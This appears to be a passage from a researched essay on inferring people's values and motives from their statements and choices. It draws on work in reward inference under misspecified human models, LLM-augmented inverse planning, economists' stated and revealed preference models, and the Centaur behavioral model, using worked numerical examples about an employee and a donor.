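Misreading the statement adds an error of 1.79 in log-odds, and misreading the night adds another 0.15. The second error is small because nearly everyone stays, but it recurs every time she stays. If the assistant treats each night as separate evidence, about a dozen nights add as much error as the newsletter.

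Even 42 percent is probably too high. That figure assumes that an employee who doesn't love the work decides separately whether to stay and what to write. But someone eager to please the manager is likely both to stay and to write what he wants to hear, so once the assistant knows that she stayed to please him, her statement adds less evidence.

Errors can also cancel. Suppose the last convenient bus leaves early, which discourages staying by 1.0. The manager and the bus then have a combined effect of 0.5, so an observer who credits the manager with 0.5 and overlooks the bus gets the disposition right by accident. But when the manager goes on holiday, the observer will predict that 82 percent stay, while only 62 percent do because the bus still leaves early.

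### More text of the same kind

Training a model on more newsletters would not correct this error. Across the whole staff, 69 percent write that they love their work, but only 30 percent do. A reader who believes that 90 percent of those who love it and 10 percent of the rest would write this will infer that 74 percent love it. Increasing the sample from 100 employees to 10,000 narrows the reader's margin of error from about 62 to 85 percent to between 73 and 75 percent, but the estimate is still wrong.

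The newsletters fit both accounts perfectly. Either 30 percent love the work and most of the others pretend to, or 74 percent love it and few of the others pretend. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which several combinations of goals and habits produce the same behavior. More newsletters couldn't separate the two accounts, but messages to friends could help because the manager doesn't read them.

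When none of the theories a learner considers is true, its estimate settles on whichever one fits best. This pattern is well known in statistics, and *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) describes it for one family of methods. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal of a task while demonstrating it to a machine. The machine learns a goal about as good as the demonstrator's own behavior, but "[n]o amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

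Experiments with models that learn from captioned images suggest the same conclusion. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) found that going from 10 to 100 billion examples did not reduce the models' association of occupations with gender. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) attributes gaps in such models' reasoning to what people leave out of captions. It found no sign that larger models or datasets close these gaps, though the trend could change at much larger scales. People leave obvious facts out of captions much as they leave the watching manager out of a newsletter, though neither study is about motives.

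### Small errors about people, large errors about values

No machine will ever have a perfect account of how people behave, so it matters whether a slightly wrong account leads it to infer slightly wrong values or badly wrong ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that either can happen.

Their pessimistic theorem concerns tasks in which people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to steer. For any model of human behavior and any set of recorded actions, there could be a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose goals the machine gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. Hong and colleagues constructed this person by changing the assumed behavior only at the exact actions the machine had recorded. Real people's biases are unlikely to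 match the recorded actions so precisely.

The optimistic theorem requires behavior to respond to goals in an orderly way. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Under this assumption,

average squared error in the inferred goal ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence between real and assumed behavior

The divergence measures how badly the machine's assumed probabilities match what people do. *c* measures how sharply behavior depends on goals, and the guarantee is weak when *c* is small. In the employee example, *c* can be no larger than *a*(1−*a*), where *a* is the probability that she stays. The multiplier 2/*c* is therefore at least 8 if half of the staff stay, about 19 if 88 percent do, and about 200 if 99 percent do.

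This suggests that small errors about people become large errors about values mainly where nearly everyone does the same thing. If the manager fires anyone who leaves early, and that threat is worth 5.0, an employee with no inclination either way stays 99.3 percent of the time. An observer who puts the threat at 4.0 expects that employee to stay 98.2 percent of the time. The observer is wrong about behavior by about one percentage point but overestimates disposition by 1.0, the same error as in the original example, where the forecasts differed by 20 points.

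Hong and colleagues also tested their theory on simulated biases and on ten people trying to land a spacecraft in a game. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the machine's model of the players more accurate, it got better at inferring where they were trying to land. This is encouraging, but the machine had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, which is far simpler than a person's values.

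In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because two sets of goals can be numerically close and still be opposites, for instance if staying late is worth 0.001 in one and −0.001 in the other. They instead measure how differently two sets of goals rank all possible ways of behaving, from 0 (the same ranking) to 1. They show that if a machine is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts later rewards, or about what the person's actions lead to, the error isn't guaranteed to be below 0.5, a distance at which the inferred goals have almost nothing to do with the real ones.

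These are also worst cases, because Skalse and Abate allow the person to have any goals. They suggest that ruling out some goals in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true ones remain. Their results show that a slightly wrong model of people can't guarantee accurate inferences, but not how often such a model leads to very inaccurate ones.

By their measure, being wrong only about how consistently people pursue their goals (β in the earlier examples) is harmless if the machine knows exactly how people behave, because it still ranks everything correctly. β matters more when the machine has little evidence. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave a machine only five pieces of feedback at a time. Overestimating β made the machine overconfident and led to poor decisions, while underestimating β did much less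 harm.

Assuming the wrong kind of bias makes a machine's inferences about values worse than assuming the wrong amount does. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), treating other kinds of irrationality as random slips, the usual assumption, hurt the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and headed for a nearby reward without noticing a better one farther away. A machine that assumed the person had seen both concluded that the nearby reward was nearly as good.

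### Means mistaken for ends

The employee may dislike late nights and work them only to get promoted. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyzes a machine that confuses means with ends. In the paper's simplest example, reaching a valuable goal requires passing through an unpleasant step, and a long wait follows before the next chance.

To adapt their example with invented figures, suppose a month of late nights is worth −1 to her and the promotion that follows is worth 20. Another 48 ordinary months then pass before she can try again, so the best plan yields 19 units every 50 months, or 0.38 a month. Suppose also that the assistant has seen her choose late nights and wrongly scores such a month at +1. By its scores, the plan that leads to promotion yields 21/50, or 0.42 a month, while working late forever yields 1 a month. It therefore schedules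 late nights every month and never lets her take the promotion, so she actually gets −1 a month, the worst possible result.

A common way of learning from people's choices can produce this mistake. It assumes that people compare only immediate rewards, although they also consider what each option leads to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this forward-looking way, a machine with unlimited data learns to value each step entirely for what it leads to. The disaster also requires a means one can repeat endlessly and an end one can reach only rarely, and their theorems about it cover only the simple example. But the confusion resembles neglecting the manager, because in both cases the machine treats something the employee puts up with as something she likes.

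### Does the shift go toward what people say?

In the running example, both errors make the assistant think that the employee loves her work, which is also what she says. Both errors lead to the same conclusion because one manager influences what she does and what she writes.

Suppose instead that she stays late and tells her friends she hates it. An assistant that reads these messages but neglects the manager's influence will overestimate how much she likes the work, so its estimate will move away from what she says. Similarly, if she leaves early and truthfully explains that her babysitter canceled, an observer who neglects circumstances may still decide that she is lazy. Neglecting circumstances shifts the inferred values toward whatever the act seems to express, so only the other error, trusting words too much, reliably shifts them toward what people say.

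A cynical reader errs in the other direction. If he thinks all employees are equally likely to praise their jobs, he learns nothing from the newsletter and stays at 30 percent, when the right answer is 39. The trusting reader's 79 is much further off. But if the employee had said the same thing in an anonymous survey, where only 10 percent of employees who don't love the work would claim to, 79 percent would be right and the cynic would make the larger mistake. A hostile reader might even decide that she stays late to make her colleagues look lazy, much as partisans attribute their opponents' acts to hatred.

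Some direct evidence suggests that language models judge motives more generously than people do. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) asked people and models to rate the motives of a whistleblower at a clinic. When he reported what he knew, all five leading models it tested rated him as more concerned for others than people did (by 0.59 to 2.40 scale points) and less interested in his own gain (by 0.56 to 1.89). They also gave more weight to a sense of duty and less to a wish to outdo others.

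In the paper's main experiment, a model answered in the roles of invented people who matched the human participants. It rated a potential whistleblower who stayed silent lower than the human participants did on every motive, including duty (−0.37) and concern for others (−0.85). The models' more favorable ratings seem to depend on the act looking admirable. A machine with this habit would infer better values than a human would for people who act well in public, but not for someone who kept quiet out of fear.

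The comparison is with human opinion, so it doesn't show who was right. People may, for example, be too suspicious of whistleblowers. The comparison makes a shift toward presentable motives more plausible for acts that people praise, but it gives no reason to expect one for acts that they condemn or overlook.

### When to trust words and when to trust acts

Whether evidence comes from words or acts matters less than how much its likelihood differs between people with different values. Its proper weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two percentages. The third column covers employees who don't love the work. The figures for nights without the manager come from subtracting his 1.5.

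| Evidence | Those who love the work | The rest | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays one night while the manager watches | 95% | 85% | 0.11 |
| Stays one night while he is away | 81% | 56% | 0.37 |
| Praises the work in the newsletter | 90% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Praises it in an anonymous survey | 90% | 10% | 2.20 |

The newsletter deserves more weight than a watched night and about as much as an unwatched night. Although the survey consists only of words, it deserves far more weight than the newsletter or either kind of night.

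Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared people's written instructions with their choices in an experiment on gambling. The 267 participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them, and then made 13 similar choices. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74 percent of the later choices from the earlier ones, 71 percent from the instructions, and 65 percent without any information about the person. Two well-selected earlier choices were as useful as the instructions.

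Instructions that Claude wrote after seeing a participant's first 13 choices worked about as well as the choices did, so the preferences could be put into words. The problem was mostly that participants had trouble doing this themselves. Among participants for whom the source made a difference, 56 percent picked the more accurate one, which is not clearly better than guessing.

Claude's prediction based on choices and its prediction based on written instructions disagreed in 25 percent of cases. Each case had only two options, so one prediction had to be right, and the three-point gap in accuracy implies that the choice-based prediction was right about 56 percent of the time. Yet when Claude had both sources, it sided with the written instructions in 67 percent of these conflicts, giving them more weight than their accuracy justified on this task. GPT-5.4 sided with the instructions in 49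 percent of its own conflicts.

The experiment favors acts in one respect, because it counts a prediction as correct if it matches what the person chooses next. A machine that learned someone's bad habit would therefore score well. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that people's true preferences may be unclear when they are impatient or want to look good, and leave such cases for later work.

Addiction is the obvious example of choices that are poor evidence of what a person wants. A smoker who wants to quit and one who doesn't both buy cigarettes most days, so it is hard to tell them apart by their purchases. A smoker's statement that she wants to quit is better evidence, even if she has failed to act on it for years, but she may only be saying it because people approve of quitting. Paying for a course to help her quit would be stronger evidence still. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered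 Large Language Models* (2026) gives a milder example, a student who keeps asking a model for direct answers. The model could learn to supply them, although on reflection she might prefer hints that help her learn.

Actions are also weak evidence when people have few options. If the next bus leaves at nine, an employee who is still at her desk at eight may have nowhere better to wait. According to Skalse and Abate, *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that misjudging which options a person had can be catastrophic. Even free choices may show only what someone likes best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning what they like. Without further assumptions about how they learn, a machine can infer their favorite option but not how they rank the others, so it would do better to ask them if the favorite is unavailable.

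Concrete requests can be better evidence of what people value than abstract priorities. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed how 1,396 people rated 29,347 chatbot answers. The participants had first rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality. These priorities did not predict which measurable features of the text the participants rewarded, though the priorities did fit how other participants perceived the models' answers. But participants whose written feedback called for brevity rewarded long answers less than others did, even when that feedback came from an earlier conversation. By analogy, an assistant planning a worker's shifts should give more weight to "I don't want to work past six on Thursdays" than to "I love my work."

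Researchers can measure some of these weights instead of guessing them. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known goal, observed how well their feedback matched it, and used the result to interpret feedback about unknown goals. They recommend doing this separately for each kind of feedback, because people may be much better at comparing two options than at demonstrating what they want. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues for adjusting the assumed reliability for each piece of feedback. Neither method is easy to apply to the newsletter, because researchers can't assign someone a love of her job.

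Until someone measures the weights, a cautious reader can average over the possibilities. If it seems equally likely that 10 or 60 percent of the rest would praise the work in the newsletter, the average is 35 percent, which gives a 52 percent probability that she loves it.

Sharp disagreement between a person's words and acts suggests that the machine has misunderstood at least one of them. Suppose the assistant thinks that her statement favors her loving the work by 9 to 1, while her habit of leaving whenever the manager is away counts against it by 90 to 1. Multiplying these gives 10 to 1 against, before allowing for how many people love the work in general, but the conflict makes that figure less trustworthy. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, propose that the machine should then fall back on a wider range of possible goals.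 It would avoid plans that are terrible if either source is right, such as giving her every late shift or taking away all her overtime pay. The drawback is that a machine that keeps too many possibilities open learns little from either source.

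## Can records of actual choices correct a model's account of motives?

A donor tells her colleagues that she supports a charity because she cares about its cause. A language model trained on many statements like hers will probably accept this explanation. But the charity has a record of when she gave and when she didn't, which a machine can use to check her explanation.

A language model first lists the motives a person might have and estimates the probability of each without consulting the record of her choices. A choice model then estimates how likely each recorded choice would be under each motive. Finally, Bayes' rule multiplies each motive's probability by the probability of her recorded choices under that motive and rescales the results to add up to 1.

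Suppose the language model gives a weight of 0.90 to caring about the cause and 0.10 to wanting to look generous. The charity sometimes asks for money in front of her colleagues and sometimes by private email. The choice model uses these invented figures:

| Motive | Gives when asked in public | Gives when asked by private email |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about the cause | 90% | 70% |
| Wanting to look generous | 90% | 20% |

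She gives at three public appeals and ignores four emails. The public gifts leave the weights unchanged, because both motives predict them equally well. Ignoring an email has a probability of 0.30 if she cares about the cause and 0.80 if she wants to look generous, so after the first one the weight of her stated motive falls to

(0.90 × 0.30) / (0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.27 / 0.35 ≈ 0.77

It falls to 0.56 after the second ignored email, 0.32 after the third and 0.15 after the fourth.

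The starting weight of 0.90 may have been too high, since donors who write about their gifts mostly give flattering reasons. If the right weight was 0.50, the language model overstated the odds ninefold, but the evidence from little more than two ignored emails is enough to correct that error. Choices can therefore correct a mistaken belief about how common a motive is, as long as the motives being compared predict different choices.

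Errors in the choice model are harder to correct. Suppose that people who care about the cause ignore 70 percent of the emails, and people who want to look generous ignore 90 percent. After four ignored emails, the weight on her caring should be 0.77, not 0.15. If she does care and answers three emails in ten, further emails will on average lower the weight the machine gives to her caring.

### Inverse planning with a language model

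*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a system that follows these steps. Inverse planning means working backward from what someone does to the beliefs and desires that would lead to it. The system's language model proposes hypotheses about what a person wants and estimates how likely each action is under each hypothesis. In the full version, ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule.

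In the first test, a character walks past an open Chinese restaurant toward a Japanese one, finds it closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The best explanation is that he likes Japanese food most and Chinese food second. The system, which used GPT-4o, gave this explanation a probability of 48 percent among 20 hypotheses. GPT-4o alone gave it 1 percent when asked directly and 12 percent when it reasoned step by step. Two other prompting methods raised the estimated probability that he preferred Chinese food, apparently because he ended up eating it.

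The researchers then tried ten routes and seven language models. The full system's conclusions correlated with those of an ideal Bayesian observer for all seven models, with the correlation reaching 0.94 for GPT-4o. Conclusions that models drew directly showed no significant correlation. Leaving the final calculation to code made no difference for GPT-4o but helped some weaker models considerably, so part of those models' difficulty was combining the evidence.

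Another test resembles the case of the assistant that stored "prefers plain food." Carol is planning a party for her coworker Alice and watches her choose four meals. In three of them, illness, location or limited availability keeps Alice from the food she likes, and in the other she chooses Thai food. The direct method put 62 percent of its probability on Alice liking plain or comfort food, and only 5 percent on the two hypotheses that matched her real tastes, Thai and Indian food. The full system gave those two 37 percent. It estimated how likely a person who loves Thai food would be to eat something plain in those circumstances, which keeps a constrained meal from counting as a preference.

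This demonstrates the method well, but it is a single story, and Alice was another language model with assigned tastes. The prompt also described her circumstances, whereas a restaurant receipt would show that she had bought soup but not that she was ill.

Gelpí and colleagues warn that the language model may propose biased or stereotyped hypotheses and may leave others out. *AutoToM* (2025), a similar system, has a language model propose only a few hypotheses and removes the unlikely ones before the calculation. This saves a lot of computation, but a motive that isn't on the list has a weight of zero, which no evidence can raise. If a model never proposes that the donor wants to look generous, the ignored emails will raise the weight of the best remaining candidate, perhaps that she cares about the cause but overlooks her email.

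### Predicting real people's choices

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, started their predictions of real people's choices from a language model's guesses about trade-offs, such as how much a traveler would pay to save an hour. If the estimate is 30 Swiss francs, each minute is worth half a franc, so a train that takes 40 minutes longer but costs 15 francs less leaves the traveler 5 francs worse off. A choice model turns such differences into probabilities, and each choice the traveler makes then adjusts the estimated trade-offs.

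The researchers tested this on 100 people from each of seven datasets about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, and set aside three of each person's choices for testing. Without data on any choices, the language model's guesses improved accuracy by 5 to 40 percentage points over a starting point with no information. Updating these guesses by Bayes' rule was up to 18 points more accurate than giving the language model the past choices and asking it to predict the next one, and it was never significantly worse.

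On most datasets, describing only the task to the language model worked almost as well as adding personal details such as age and income. The model mainly contributed knowledge of how people in general make such choices. By one measure of accuracy, that knowledge was as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 people, depending on the dataset. The plausible ranges the model gave for each trade-off were also far too narrow, and Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen them about 16-fold before the system could learn properly from choices.

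These results show that choices can correct a model's estimate of how much someone values an hour, but they don't show why the person values it. Six of the seven datasets also come from surveys in which people chose between hypothetical options, and only the seventh, from London, records real trips.

### How economists combine words and acts

Economists have long known that people don't always do what they say they would. In *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990), Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa analyzed commuters' choices of transport and found that stated intentions help to predict behavior if one corrects their biases and errors. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, applied the approach to a Japanese rail route whose operator wanted to run more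 trains with high-grade cars. They described each option's value with two equations:

value in actual choices = β*x* + α*w* + random error

value in survey choices = β*x* + γ*z* + random error

Here *x* contains features such as cost and travel time, and β measures how much each one matters. The researchers assume that β is the same in both equations, meaning that people make the same trade-offs in surveys as in real trips. The equations differ in their other terms. α*w* covers influences that the researchers allow to differ in actual travel, and γ*z* covers survey bias and the appeal of services that don't exist yet.

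The random errors can also differ in size. If survey answers are noisier, preferences will look weaker in the survey than they are, just as frequent slips made a preference for A over B look weak in the earlier example. The researchers therefore add a scale factor, μ, to the survey equation and estimate it along with the other parameters by finding the values that make both sets of choices most probable.

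Suppose 60 percent of people say they would pay $10 for a concert, but only 30 percent of a similar group buy a ticket. The bias term is the difference between these figures on the log-odds scale, about 1.25. If 80 percent say they would pay for a second concert, subtracting 1.25 from the log-odds gives a forecast of 53 percent. This assumes that survey answers are as noisy as real purchases and that people exaggerate equally about both concerts.

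In the rail study, μ was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so the survey answers seemed about as noisy as the actual choices. For business travelers, saving an hour on the train was worth about 1,500 yen according to actual choices, 400 yen according to the survey, and 560 yen according to both together. These figures are rough, because none of the underlying effects of travel time was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

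The model reproduced the existing number of rail trips almost exactly, but Morikawa and colleagues point out that its constants guarantee this. Its forecast that more high-grade trains would attract about 289,000 extra rail trips a year would be a harder test. That forecast depends on what bus and car passengers said they would do. The bias constants can correct a general tendency to overstate interest in trains, but if people exaggerated the appeal of the high-grade cars in particular, the constants would not correct for it and the forecast would be too high.

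Much of this carries over to motives. A machine could study donors who have explained their gifts and also received private appeals, and estimate how much more often they claim to care than their private giving suggests. It could then use that estimate to correct the claims of donors for whom it has only speeches. *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden, 2002) similarly treats people's ratings and attitudes as indicators of something researchers cannot observe directly. A machine could likewise treat a stated reason as fallible evidence of a motive.

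A single correction for everyone may be too crude, since some donors are more candid than others. In *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles*, Brownstone, Bunch and Train (1999) found that models allowing tastes to vary between households fitted Californians' actual and hypothetical car choices significantly better than a standard model did.

The economists' goal is harder to apply to a model's account of motives. They want to forecast what people will do, so they treat actual choices as the standard and correct what people say to match. A rail operator has little need to know whether a passenger likes trains or has an employer who refunds only rail tickets. Both influences would go into the constant for actual rail travel, and the forecast would stay accurate until the employer changed the rule. An assistant that used the same method to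 explain why an employee stays late would include her manager's pressure in its estimate of what she likes.

### A model trained on ten million choices

The second step of the method requires accurate predictions of behavior, which a language model may not provide. GPT-4o, for example, greatly overestimated how often people follow expected value. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to predict what each participant in a psychology experiment did next. The training data were text transcripts of 160 experiments, with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

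Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than existing psychological models in all but one of the experiments where the two were compared. Its average score corresponds to a probability of about 64 percent for the choices people actually made, compared with 57 percent for the psychological models and 56 percent for Llama without the extra training. It also did better than Llama on experiments with a new story, a new structure or a new subject.

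Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to correct an explanation. Participants in one experiment chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings. DeepSeek-R1 proposed that they picked the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, followed the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formula, which fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study. They looked at choices that Centaur predicted well but the formula didn't. In these, people picked a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the new formula fitted about as well as Centaur.

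This is close to the method we would want for motives, in which a language model generates an explanation, comparing it with people's choices reveals its mistakes, and a better explanation replaces it. But the researchers revised the rule after looking at the same choices they used to measure its fit, so it needs testing on new participants. The rule also describes how people combined the ratings, which is easier to establish than why they wanted a product. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) takes the approach further by using Centaur's simulated choices to develop theories, then testing those theories on ten experiments with real people.

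Critics dispute how much Centaur's predictions reveal about people. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had it play a game in which one of two options pays off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, until the odds switch halfway through. When Centaur had to continue from its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly to the switch, and in some runs it kept choosing the first option to the end. Yet it predicted a simulated player's next choice well when it could see that player's previous choices. A rule that people repeat their last choice would also predict most choices correctly, but it contains no information about why people make them. Similarly, one can use the fact that an employee stayed late yesterday to predict that she will stay late tonight, whether she loves the work or fears her manager.

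The two groups disagree about a second game, which tests whether people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur explored much as people do, while Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce the effect of the number of turns left.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Centaur did worse but still beat the psychological models on all four. The same happened when they replaced the instructions with an order always to choose the letter J. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns. The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because the transcripts showed people choosing other letters, and a good model would predict that they would continue. But if a model can predict choices without being told what the task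 is, its accuracy is weak evidence that it captures the reasons for them.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on its way to becoming a model of behavior without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's outputs cannot show that a system works as people do. But a choice model can be useful without working like a mind. The bigger obstacle for the donor example is that Centaur learned to predict what people choose in a given task, while the method requires predictions of what people with a given motive would choose. Its training data also come mainly from experiments on learning and decision-making, with little about social life and no details about individual participants.

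### When the pressure never changes

If everyone in the record is always under the same pressure, a model can get better at predicting their choices without learning how much that pressure contributes. In the earlier office example, the manager's pressure and the staff's disposition to stay late add up to 2.0 in log-odds. If he watches every night, the model can learn only that total from the records, and another thousand nights would only make its estimate of the total more precise. But if he is away on some nights and 62 percent of the staff stay anyway, their disposition is 0.5, so the pressure is 2.0 - 0.5 = 1.5.

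This calculation assumes that nothing else changes when he is away. Suppose he takes time off in quiet weeks, when having less to do lowers the log-odds of staying by 0.5. The staff's disposition in a normal week and the manager's pressure are then both 1.0, but the subtraction still gives 0.5 for disposition and 1.5 for pressure. Choosing his days off at random would solve this, because quiet weeks would be about as common with him as without him. Any influence that never varies, such as everyone's need to keep the job, would still be part of the measured disposition.

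Transport researchers have a similar problem when cost and travel time rise together in the records, since they can't tell which one deters people. Morikawa and colleagues recommend surveys partly because researchers can vary cost and time separately in hypothetical trips. Researchers could likewise ask employees what they would do if the manager were away. The answers might be biased, but they would provide information about a situation the records don't contain.

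Records also rarely show what else a person could have chosen. In the rail study, 133 of the 274 rail passengers said they had no other way to travel, as did 17 of 89 bus passengers and 40 of 82 car passengers. A model given only the ticket sales would count all 274 rail passengers as preferring the train. The researchers could correct for this by excluding people without alternatives from their estimates, but only because the questionnaire had asked whether people had another way to travel.

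Researchers usually test a choice model on choices it hasn't seen, but this can miss these problems. If every appeal in the donor's record is public, models that assume either motive will predict the donor's responses to the held-out appeals equally well. Researchers should instead hold out choices from a different situation, for example by fitting the model to responses to public appeals and testing it on responses to private ones.

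### Motives that predict the same choices

Observing choices in varied situations may still not distinguish every pair of motives. The donor who gives in public and ignores private emails may want to look generous, or she may care about the cause and overlook her email. If both explanations predict that she gives 90 percent of the time in public and 20 percent by email, the record can never help distinguish them, and their relative weights will stay where the language model set them. If the model learned from flattering accounts, it will keep favoring the flattering explanation. The charity could send her private letters, which she would probably answer if she merely overlooks email.

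Suppose the letters show that she gives only when others are watching. The machine still has to work out what this shows about her values. She may enjoy a reputation for generosity, in which case it could help her by telling her about the next public appeal, or she may hate being put on the spot, in which case it should warn her about the appeal. Letting her choose whether to attend would help distinguish these motives, because someone who enjoys the attention will come and someone who feels cornered will tend to stay away.

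That inference also requires an assumption that people generally avoid what they dislike and seldom avoid things by mistake. The ideal assistant in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), which infers what travelers want from the flights they choose, also needs a setting for how rational they are. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone cannot supply such assumptions. If shyness keeps the donor away from an appeal she would have enjoyed, a machine that treats her absence as a considered choice will again mistake her shyness for a preference.
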